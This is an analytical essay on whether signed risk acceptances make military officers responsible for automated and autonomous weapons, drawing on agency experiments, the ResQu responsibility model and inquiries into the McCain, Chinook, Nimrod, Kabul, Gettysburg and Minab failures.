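When a subordinate feels less responsible for carrying out an order, the superior who gave it doesn't necessarily feel more responsible. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) had volunteers play a commander, an agent and a victim. The agents' sense of agency fell when they obeyed, and the commanders' also fell when they had an agent deliver shocks to the victim. If the same happens between a colonel and a lieutenant, each may feel that the other is more responsible for the launch.

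Refusing may not feel like a fully personal choice either. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* reports that people showed a weaker sense of agency on the timing test when they disobeyed an instruction than when they obeyed it. This effect appeared stronger in officer cadets than in civilians, but the evidence for that difference was marginal.

These tests involve key presses and delays of less than a second, whereas a colonel may spend weeks deciding whether to field a munition. They also measure a feeling of authorship, while ownership in Fischer and Ravizza's sense is a belief that one is a fair target of others' reactions, so a soldier could feel like a tool and still correctly believe that blame would be fair.

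### How much of the decision is the signer's own

Engineers have tried to measure a person's influence directly, without asking how it feels. The responsibility quantification model, which Douer and Meyer (2018) set out in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, applies to a person who acts on a machine's advice. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event that is certain to happen has none. If Y is the machine's recommendation and X is the person's choice, the human share of responsibility is

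share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about what the person will do, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the machine recommended. If the recommendation always settles the choice, nothing remains and the share is 0. If the person's choice has no connection with the recommendation, the share is 1.

Suppose the army adds software that recommends either "launch" or "hold", each half the time, and the lieutenant follows both recommendations equally often. The lieutenant then launches half the time, so H(X) is one bit. If the lieutenant follows the software 98 per cent of the time, then

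H(X|Y) = −0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.029 + 0.113 ≈ 0.14

and the human share is 0.14 divided by 1, or about 14 per cent. If the lieutenant follows it 90 per cent of the time, the same sum gives 0.137 + 0.332, or about 0.47. Disagreeing with the machine one time in ten instead of one time in fifty more than triples the lieutenant's share.

The score can't show why the lieutenant agreed. A lieutenant who studied every target, reached an independent view and agreed with the software 98 per cent of the time because it is usually right would score 0.14, but so would one who approved everything without looking, apart from an occasional random refusal. A lieutenant who ignored the software and guessed would score 1. For an official who has never refused a request, the score is undefined, because H(X) is zero and the ratio becomes zero divided by zero.

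The model therefore measures causal influence, not diligence or blame. Douer and Meyer distinguish this causal responsibility from the role-responsibility that comes with a post, and they worry about the gap between them. An army can write any duty into an acceptance form, but the form doesn't increase the signer's influence. Douer and Meyer think that falsely claiming a person is responsible may expose that person to unjustified legal liability and self-blame.

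They applied the model to a weapon that identifies targets and needs some human involvement before it attacks. In their calculations, if the weapon is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, a fully rational operator's share falls below 20 per cent. If it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero. The share rises again if the operator and the designers have very different views about how bad a wrong attack is, because the operator then has a reason to distrust even an accurate machine. These figures assume that the operator knows how good the weapon is and that conditions stay the same, and neither assumption holds for the munition when the dust rises.

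The score also covers only the choices a person makes once the system is in use. It leaves out the colonel's decision to field the munition, and he may bear a great deal of responsibility even if the lieutenant's share is tiny.

### Calculated, measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the model in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, with 60 students in one experiment and 30 in another. The students played factory inspectors who accepted or rejected items according to the length of a rectangle on a screen. Defective items tended to have longer rectangles than good ones, but the two ranges overlapped. A red or green light showed whether an automatic classifier had classified the item as defective. Each student made 100 decisions with each of two classifiers, and the researchers analyzed only the second half of each set.

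The researchers gave some students a hard task, on which they could get about 69 per cent of items right unaided, and others an easy one, on which they could get about 87 per cent right. The classifiers had the same two levels of accuracy. In the last row of the table, the classifier was just as good at telling items apart but gave many more false alarms, because it was set to weigh a missed defect far more heavily than the students did. The students rated how much they had contributed on a scale from 1 to 7.

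| Student | Classifier | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Weak | Strong (second experiment) | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Weak | Strong, many false alarms | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The calculated shares are close to the measured ones except where a weak student had a strong classifier. Those students should have left nearly everything to the classifier, but they overrated themselves and intervened so often that they did worse than if they had simply copied its light.

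The students' feelings of responsibility were more accurate than their behaviour. They felt least responsible in the conditions where they contributed least, and they would have judged another person in the same position similarly. But their feelings depended more on how good they thought the classifier was than on how much they had contributed. If officers are similar, a colonel who reads "0.5 per cent error rate" will trust the munition and feel less responsible for what it does, whatever he signs. A line saying that nobody tested it in dust might make him feel more responsible than the word "responsibility" on the form.

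Observers may judge a user's responsibility differently than the user does. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (2022), Douer and Meyer paired each user of an automated aid with an observer, and the observers gave too little weight to the machine's abilities when they judged how responsible the user was. Anyone who reads a signed form after an accident is also judging as an observer.

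### Telling people that they are responsible

The experiment closest to an acceptance form comes from hiring. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose job applicants with the help of an AI system that sometimes made mistakes. They gave one group general information, warned another that the system could make errors, and told a third that they were responsible for the decision. They then measured how thoroughly each person checked the applicants' details. People warned about errors checked more, but contrary to the researchers' expectations, people told they were responsible did not. Participants who checked more tended to make better choices.

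Kupfer and colleagues also cite flight simulator research in which making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy did reduce uncritical reliance on automation. The results may differ because participants understood "responsible" differently. Pilots who expect somebody to examine their flying have a reason to check their instruments, while a sentence on a screen is easy to forget. If so, a signature would reduce uncritical reliance only if the signer expected questions about the decision, even when nothing had gone wrong.

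Recent work pays more attention to whether the person approving a decision really influences it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that an operator can remain responsible for the final decision while the system shifts their attention and confidence. *Owning what one did not make*, a theoretical paper about creative work with AI, predicts that people will feel more answerable for a result the more they feel they shaped it, even if their authority to approve it stays the same. If so, a colonel who chose the ridge and the hours for the munition would feel more answerable than one who approved a finished plan, even though both signed the same page.

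Influence can conflict with safety, however. *Don't blame me* (2026) tested whether having fewer options changed how responsible people judged themselves to be when overseeing a delivery drone. Participants saw six possible responses to a dangerous situation, and an AI system either left all six available or blocked some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. An army would face the same conflict if it programmed the munition to refuse launches in dust. The block would protect the truck, but the lieutenant would have less of a decision to take responsibility for.

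### The experiment that nobody has run

An army could test its acceptance form with simulated launches. It would recruit officers who sign such forms in their real jobs and give each of them a long file on the munition, with one page stating that nobody had tested it in dust. The officers would then decide whether to launch in a series of scenarios, some of them in dust. Researchers would randomly choose which officers had to sign the lieutenant's acceptance sentence first and, separately, which had to answer written questions about the munition's limits. They could then separate the effect of signing from the effect of having to learn those limits.

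A study of whether signing improves officers' understanding would need to count two kinds of mistake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice from an AI system and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. An officer who launches in dust because the software wrongly recommends it is over-relying. If signing only frightened officers, they would refuse launches in both dust and clear weather, so the study would have to include clear-weather launches to distinguish fear from understanding.

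To test ownership, the researchers would ask officers, before any simulated accident, whether others would be likely to blame them for a wrong attack and whether that blame would be fair. Signing might make officers expect more blame without changing whether they think it fair. Some officers should be ordered to sign, and others allowed to decline. The analysis would have to include those who decline, because otherwise signing would look effective only because the doubtful officers had left.

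The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose half of the officers who don't sign take the missing dust trials into account. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 65 per cent among those who sign, at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, the study would need about 170 officers in each group. Detecting a rise to 55 per cent would take about 1,560 in each. Research on honesty oaths suggests that any effect may be that small. An army that found an effect that small could hardly treat a signature as proof that the signer understood the weapon.

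The officers should also return after some weeks, since the lieutenant's form covers six months of launches. If those who answered the questions still remember the dust and those who only signed do not, the army should keep the questions and repeat them before each operation.

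## Who was blamed after military systems failed

Armed forces have investigated many real accidents and mistaken attacks, and the reports often show who approved a system, what those people knew and whom the authorities punished when it failed. The record is mixed on whether sign-offs mainly produce scapegoats, with junior people blamed because of papers they signed while the seniors who made the important decisions escape. Hardly any of these cases involved a weapon that chose its own targets, so they are better evidence of how armed forces assign blame in general than of how they will assign it when autonomous weapons fail.

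### A destroyer steered by touch screen

On 21 August 2017 the US destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore. Ten sailors died and 48 suffered injuries. The crew steered through touch screens, part of a navigation system that Northrop Grumman had built so that fewer sailors could run the bridge. Investigators ruled out a malfunction. But in a 2019 investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Miller, Rose and colleagues showed how the design of the system turned small mistakes into a collision:

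1. The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, had lost faith in the system's automated functions after months of false alarms. He ordered the crew to use a backup mode. In the normal mode, two sailors must both confirm before steering moves from one console to another. In the backup mode, any console can take it.
2. The helmsman, who had joined the Navy six months earlier, was struggling to control both steering and speed. The captain told a sailor at the next console to take over the speed. Somehow the steering moved there too.
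3. The helmsman turned his wheel, nothing happened, and he reported a loss of steering. A small box on each screen showed which console had control, but neither sailor noticed it.
4. The sailors moved the controls for the two propeller shafts one at a time, and the shafts stopped working together. When an officer ordered the ship to slow down, only the left one slowed, and the ship swung left. The tanker hit it three minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's report.

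The Navy had a signed record that these sailors were competent. According to Soule's summary of the official reports, *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, two of them were on loan from a ship without this system. The captain signed one man's qualification card on the day he arrived and the other's soon afterwards. The ship's version of the qualification standard didn't require sailors to show that they could transfer steering or engine control between consoles. So a card could be accurate without covering the skill that mattered that night, just as the munition's error rate didn't account for dust.

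Chief Petty Officer Jeffery Butler, the senior enlisted man responsible for training, had cleared the two sailors for work without proper training because they already had qualifications from their old ship. He had himself trained for about an hour with an experienced helmsman and then read the manuals. USNI News reported in *Senior Enlisted USS McCain Sailor Pleads Guilty to Dereliction Charge in Collision* (2018) that he told the court he had asked for technicians to come and "they never showed". The McCain was then the only ship in its fleet with the system, so he had few people nearby to ask. The ship's manual was three years out of date, and higher commands had waived the requirement that the ship carry a specially trained technician.

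The Navy punished people at several levels:

| Post | What happened |
|---|---|
| Helmsman | Lost pay and rank, and went on probation |
| Chief petty officer | Lost pay and received a reprimand, then pleaded guilty to dereliction and lost a rank |
| Second in command | Lost his post and received a punitive reprimand |
| Captain | Lost his command, pleaded guilty to dereliction, received a reprimand and forfeited $6,000 |
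| Five commanders above the captain, four of them admirals | Lost their posts or had to leave |
| People who developed the system or chose to install it | No known consequences by 2019 |

Prosecutors charged the captain with negligent homicide and hazarding a vessel but withdrew both charges under a plea agreement, according to Task & Purpose's *McCain Skipper Was Fined After Accepting Responsibility For The Collision*. The court fined him $6,000. Butler, the chief, asked to keep his rank because it was worth about $200,000 in retirement pay, and the judge refused. Comparing the two sums leaves out part of the captain's punishment, since he also lost his command and probably any hope of promotion. Even so, the chief's punishment does not seem lighter.

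The official findings put much of the responsibility above both men. NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to poor training and inadequate procedures. The NTSB found that the crew's confusion and the use of the backup mode contributed, and that the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely. According to Navy Times' *Sailors driving the McCain were not qualified to be on watch* (2017), the Navy's own inquiry found that even the most senior officer responsible for training standards did not know how to transfer control between consoles.

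Butler was not blameless. He knew how little training he had received, and he could have told the captain that the borrowed sailors weren't ready. He also said in court that he could have done more. But prosecutors charged him partly with failing to understand a system that, on ProPublica's evidence, the Navy did not fully understand either. The people who sent the ship to sea with that system and one hour of instruction never had to explain that decision in court. On the three tests for scapegoating, Butler had some knowledge and some control, and his prosecution drew attention away from others. The captain is a weaker example of a scapegoat, because he knew the system was unreliable and had rejected advice to put extra crew on watch before entering the strait.

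It is unclear how much the signed cards mattered to either prosecution. Butler's duty to train sailors came with his post, so prosecutors would have had a case against him even without a signed card. The five commanders above the captain lost their jobs because they were in charge, as Kraska's account of command would predict.

The Navy afterwards told every destroyer captain to assign steering and speed to different sailors, as Sanchez had ordered, although he did it without planning and in heavy traffic. In late 2018 it added a sign-off requiring captains to certify that their crews can transfer control between consoles. This is much better than the old card because it identifies the hazard, and a captain can test it by watching the crew do it. But it again places the burden on the captain, and a captain who certifies a crew trained from a bad manual would be in much the same position as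 Sanchez.

### Two pilots and a doubtful release to service

On 2 June 1994 an RAF Chinook helicopter, ZD576, flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland in poor visibility. All 29 people aboard died, most of them intelligence specialists who worked in Northern Ireland. The aircraft was a newly upgraded model with software controlling its engines. A contractor checking that software had stopped after finding 486 anomalies in less than a fifth of the code. The Ministry of Defence's own test centre at Boscombe Down could not recommend the software. A senior air force officer nevertheless signed the release to service in November 1993, which let squadrons fly the new model. The test centre's pilots suspended trial flights shortly before the crash.

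The helicopter carried no flight recorders, and the RAF's board of inquiry could not establish why it crashed. Two air marshals then reviewed the inquiry and found the two dead pilots grossly negligent because they had flown on towards high ground in cloud. RAF rules allowed such a finding against dead aircrew only where there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever". A Scottish judicial inquiry in 1996 could not determine the cause, and a House of Lords committee concluded in 2002 that the air marshals had not been justified. The ministry kept the finding until 2011, when a review under the retired judge Lord Philip concluded that the air marshals had not applied the standard properly. The defence secretary then withdrew the finding and apologised to the pilots' families.

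No inquiry has shown that the software caused the crash, and the pilots may have made a mistake. But the air marshals were unjust to blame them with a certainty the evidence could not support, when the pilots could not answer. Their finding also made the decision to release the aircraft look less important than it was. The inquiries didn't produce the evidence about motives needed to prove that anyone intended this.

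The signed documents did not determine who was blamed. An RAF captain signs the aircraft's technical log before a flight, but the air marshals faulted the pilots for how they flew. A much more senior officer signed the document that mattered most to the question of airworthiness, and it did not lead to any finding against him. Signed evidence of a senior decision helps only if the people running the inquiry want to follow it. Families and campaigners spent years asking about the release, and relatives of the passengers were still demanding a public inquiry in 2025.

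### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, twelve years after the Chinook crash, an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a hot air duct beside one of the tanks. The government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to examine the wider reasons. His review, published in 2009, did trace responsibility up the chain of people who had signed.

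Between 2001 and 2005 the manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote a safety case for the Nimrod, a documented argument that the aircraft was safe enough to fly. Its customer was a project team at the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The safety case rated a fire in that compartment as improbable and therefore tolerable. In Haddon-Cave's account, QinetiQ approved the work without properly checking how BAE had rated the risks. The ministry's project leader handed the task to a more junior colleague and did not supervise it closely enough.

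People assumed that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, so they wrote the safety case to confirm what they already believed. Each organisation could also treat the others' approval as a reason to stop checking. The munition's three signers were in the same position, because each relied on somebody else for the part they lacked.

Haddon-Cave criticised ten people by name: five from the ministry and the armed forces, three from BAE and two from QinetiQ. They included the project team's leader, a group captain, the RAF equivalent of the colonel in the invented case. He criticised the two highest-ranking people, both retired four-star officers, for imposing budget cuts and a reorganisation that had distracted people from safety, so the criticism did not depend on their having signed the safety case.

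Haddon-Cave's inquiry is the best evidence against the claim that sign-offs make scapegoats of juniors. He could ask the safety case's authors, reviewers and approving customer what they had read. If the ministry had relied on verbal assurances, he would have had much less evidence. The group captain could not easily say that he had no way of knowing, since anyone who read the hazard log closely could have seen how much of it was unfinished. He was in a position to understand, as the tracing condition requires, even if he didn't.

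The review could only criticise, and none of the ten stood trial over the crash. The approvals did nothing to prevent it and probably made it a little more likely by reassuring everybody. The ministry responded with the duty-holder rules.

### Ten deaths in Kabul and no punishment

On 29 August 2021 a US drone crew and its commanders followed a white car through Kabul for about eight hours. They believed it carried explosives for an attack on the airport, and a commander with the authority to order a strike did so. The missile killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an aid organisation, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon first described the strike as necessary and later called it a tragic mistake.

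The Air Force's inspector general found no violation of law. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias, in which the crew read each new observation as support for what they already believed. Video showed a child in the area two minutes before the missile hit, but the team did not notice the child in time. The inspector general left decisions about discipline to commanders. In December 2021 the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted two senior generals' recommendation to punish nobody.

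One of those generals led Central Command, which had carried out the strike. The generals may have been right that everybody made honest mistakes, but the families had little reason to trust a decision not to punish that came from the same chain of command. Nobody faced a court-martial after the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 or after Patriot batteries shot down allied jets in 2003, either.

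The philosopher Bartek Chomanski uses Kabul to argue that Taddeo and Blanchard's moral gambit would fail in practice. He imagines a high-ranking officer who knowingly accepts responsibility for an autonomous weapon that then does serious damage nobody predicted. Chomanski argues that if this acceptance means anything, the officer should face some adverse consequence, whether criminal, professional or reputational, unless there is an excellent reason to spare him. Without one, the responsibility is "nominal", which was Taddeo and Blanchard's complaint about responsibility that merely comes with an office.

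He expects that Jay would face nothing, for three reasons to do with incentives:

- Commanders decide whether a case goes to trial, and an investigation may call their own judgement into question. Chomanski cites a 2014 Amnesty International report which found that cases of civilian deaths in Afghanistan depended largely on soldiers' own accounts and that commanders had little reason to pursue them.
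- Voters and elected officials know little about military operations and tend to defer to the people who do. Some of the facts are secret.
- Reporters are few and rely on officials for access. In 2010 only ten covered the Pentagon full-time.

Taddeo and Blanchard want audits and procedures for redress, but the same institutions would run them. Chomanski grants that the gambit would still have some value. Jay might blame himself, and people outside the military might blame him, which could at least expose the failure of the official process.

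The McCain and Nimrod cases count against the general version of this argument. The US Navy removed five commanders above the captain within months, and a British government commissioned the review that named four-star officers. In both cases, though, the dead were the country's own service members. Their relatives lived in the same country as the investigators, could attend hearings and could write to their members of parliament or Congress. Ahmadi's relatives had none of these advantages. Militaries may therefore have more incentive to hold people accountable for deaths on their own side than for harm to foreigners. One exception is the American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, which killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members, including a general, but brought no criminal charges.

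The truck driver in the invented case is a foreigner. If the pattern holds, the army would be more likely to find that nobody had broken any rule than to make the lieutenant a scapegoat.

### A shot-down jet and a bombed school

Two recent American cases offer a further test, but the Navy and the Pentagon have kept most of the details private.

In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser Gettysburg mistook two American fighter jets over the Red Sea for anti-ship missiles, fired missiles at them and shot one down. The jet's crew survived. The Gettysburg carries the Aegis combat system, which can track and engage targets with a high degree of automation. The Navy's report, published with heavy redactions in December 2025, concentrated on people. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the findings on this and three other accidents in the same group of ships pointed to inadequate training and poor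 performance by crews and commanders. Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* reports that investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it.

The Navy had removed the captain from his post in January 2025, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). A senior official told reporters that the Navy had also acted against all the operators involved, with measures ranging from retraining to proceedings under military law, but that he felt no obligation to publish the results. Withholding them spares the junior operators the treatment that the Air France pilots received in the press, but it also prevents anyone outside the Navy from checking whether a junior operator was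 punished for a fault in training or equipment.

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the American war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg reporters that many small failures, rather than one disastrous decision, led to the strike (*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). They blamed outdated intelligence, hurried planning, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and too much reliance on AI tools.

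The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it that way. An intelligence analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a separate system, according to the Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. Some staff expected Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting software, to catch outdated intelligence. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing showed its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts said that the government is responsible for the data. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, and that no one from the civilian protection teams reviewed the site.

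This is the problem of the engineer and the colonel on a much larger scale. The analyst saw the change at the site but did not choose targets. The people who chose them thought software was checking for such changes, but its maker says it was never meant to do that. A missing signature was probably not the problem, since more approvals by people looking at the same database would have repeated the mistake.

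United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the Minab strike was a war crime. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The retired general David Petraeus said in October 2026 that he believes a human made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). But the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 23 October, and until it does, outsiders can't tell who approved the target, what that person had seen or whether anyone has been disciplined. Chomanski would predict that in such a case nobody is disciplined.

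### If accountability worked too well

Chomanski also asks what would happen if he were wrong and armed forces did punish people who lost a moral gambit. He thinks this would create the opposite problem. Officers would see that they get blamed when a weapon goes wrong but hardly ever for not using one, so they would hold weapons back even when using them would save lives.

Chomanski draws a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States. Critics say that the agency is too slow because people blame it when a bad drug harms patients but not when patients die waiting for a good one. Chomanski quotes Henry Miller, who led the review of a new form of insulin in the early 1980s. Miller's team was ready to approve it after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling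 but would not sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

In Chomanski's military example, an officer called Kay has an autonomous weapon that is still going through an ethics audit when a good opportunity to use it arises. The analysis clearly favours using it, but Kay waits for the audit to finish because nobody will blame her for following the usual practice, and people die whom the weapon could have saved. Chomanski acknowledges that soldiers may tolerate more risk than drug regulators, but he cites legal scholars who complain that United Nations peacekeepers fear penalties for acting more than penalties for failing to act, even though most missions since the Srebrenica massacre of 1995 have had the power to use force to protect civilians.

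He wants anyone who proposes a scheme of responsibility to say how it changes the balance between wrongly using a weapon and wrongly failing to use one. He does not conclude that armed forces should drop the gambit.

In the insulin case, the supervisor's signature was supposed to ensure a careful decision, but it made him think about his own reputation. A colonel who refuses to launch in dust, though, may be showing the care that the signature is meant to ensure. Reviewers can distinguish prudence from self-protection if refusals are as open to question as approvals. If the colonel had to record why he refused, a reviewer could see whether he wrote "untested in dust" or only "further review needed". Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum already requires officials who refuse a request to record their reasons.

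Wartime pressure may make the fear of blame weaker than Chomanski supposes. If a colonel keeps the munition on the ground and his soldiers die as a result, their friends, who know him, will blame him. He is less likely to face blame from the friends of people he kills by launching, because they live on the other side of the ridge.

### How people divide blame between a person and a machine

Experiments on blame help explain whom the public will accept as the culprit. In a 2020 study, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to judge accidents in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine hit a pedestrian. One drove and the other could step in. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. The researchers warned that the public may therefore underreact to faults in the automated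 part of shared systems.

In the dust case, the munition mistook a truck for armour and the lieutenant launched when a careful person would have waited. If people judge weapons as they judge cars, they will notice the lieutenant's mistake more than the munition's, and so more than any mistake by the engineer or the manufacturer. On a clear night, when the lieutenant did everything right, they would be more willing to blame the machine. Awad and colleagues' result is therefore a warning about failures in which both the person and the machine err, which are the usual kind. The McCain collision and the Uber crash both involved poor design and human mistakes.

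Markus Kneer and Markus Christen (2024) gave people in the United States, Germany and Japan a version of Sparrow's story about an autonomous weapon that kills surrendering soldiers. Participants were quite willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. This result could be reconciled with the car experiments, because the studies made different comparisons. Awad and colleagues compared a human and a machine in the same accident, while Kneer and Christen looked at how involving an autonomous system affects the blame that humans receive. A commander could get less blame for an autonomous weapon's actions than for a soldier's, and still get more than the weapon does.

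If Kneer and Christen are right, the scapegoat argument overlooks that an army could benefit from blaming the weapon. An official who says that "the system misidentified the target" invites the public to blame something that can't be punished. Nobody loses their career, and no named person has to explain why the army fielded the weapon. A signed risk acceptance would make that harder because it names the person who accepted the risk.

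In 2019, Bertram Malle and colleagues studied a choice closer to Kay's. In their scenario, a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone had to decide whether to strike a terrorist compound and risk killing a child, or cancel and risk a terrorist attack. More than 80 per cent of those willing to judge the machines in moral terms said that the strike should go ahead, whichever agent was deciding. They blamed the human pilot more for cancelling than for launching, but did not judge the machines in the same way. The researchers thought that participants saw the pilot, but not the machines, as part of a chain of command that expected a strike. This is evidence against Chomanski's worry that caution is always the safer choice for an officer's reputation.

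The participants were members of the public who read short stories. Members of a court-martial see evidence and hear from lawyers, and military officers may judge one another more harshly or more kindly than civilians would. None of the experiments varied whether the human had signed anything. A researcher could easily test this by telling half of the participants that the lieutenant had signed a form accepting responsibility. If that half blamed the lieutenant more, although the form changed nothing about what the lieutenant knew or could do, that would be direct evidence for the scapegoat claim.

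### Juniors, seniors or nobody

| Case | Who had approved what | Who took the blame | What the main inquiries found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinook ZD576, 1994 | A senior officer released the aircraft to service | Two dead pilots, until 2011 | No basis for certainty about negligence |
| Nimrod XV230, 2006 | A project team, BAE and QinetiQ approved the safety case | Ten named people, two of them four-star officers | A careless safety case and damaging cuts |
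| John S. McCain, 2017 | The captain signed sailors' qualification cards | Helmsman, chief, captain and several admirals | Poor oversight, training and design |
| Kabul, 2021 | A commander ordered the strike | Nobody | Mistakes and confirmation bias, but no broken law |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | The captain ordered the missile launch | The captain in public, operators in private | Poor training and judgement |
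| Minab, 2026 | Not public | Not yet known | Pentagon inquiry unpublished |

Only the Chinook finding placed all the official blame on fairly junior people, and the pilots' signatures played no part in it. The McCain's helmsman and chief were punished alongside their seniors, and the Gettysburg's captain lost his command. Armed forces therefore do not always punish the bottom of the chain. The cases better support a narrower claim, that punishment tends to reach the people who commanded or operated the equipment and rarely those who designed it, tested it or chose to buy it. The Nimrod review did reach that second group, but with criticism instead of penalties.

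Blame seems to have depended more on who ran the inquiry than on who had signed. Outsiders examined the Nimrod crash and, eventually, the Chinook crash, and both times the findings shifted from the aircrew towards the institution. The NTSB, also an outside body, listed the Navy's lack of effective oversight first in the McCain collision, while the Navy's prosecutors pursued two men from the ship. In the Kabul case, the chain of command made the decision itself. An army that wants its forms to assign blame fairly may gain more from an independent investigator with access to all of them than from a better form.

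Five cases with a known outcome are far too few to estimate a rate. No court in these cases convicted anyone for approving equipment, but even if the five were a random sample of military failures, such convictions could still occur in up to about 52 per cent of cases, by the same method that gave the upper limits for the munition's trials. The five are not a random sample. They became famous because many people died, families campaigned or journalists found documents. Cases that got little publicity would be missing, such as a sergeant who lost a promotion after a drone crashed in training, or a colonel who took the blame for a sergeant.

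These cases are also not enough to isolate the effect of a signature. That would require pairs of similar failures, one with a signed acceptance and one without, and nobody has assembled them. Most of the people in the table would have faced the same questions without signing, because of the posts they held. The cases where sign-off worked best are missing, because when an official finds a gap in the testing and refuses to sign, there is no accident to investigate.
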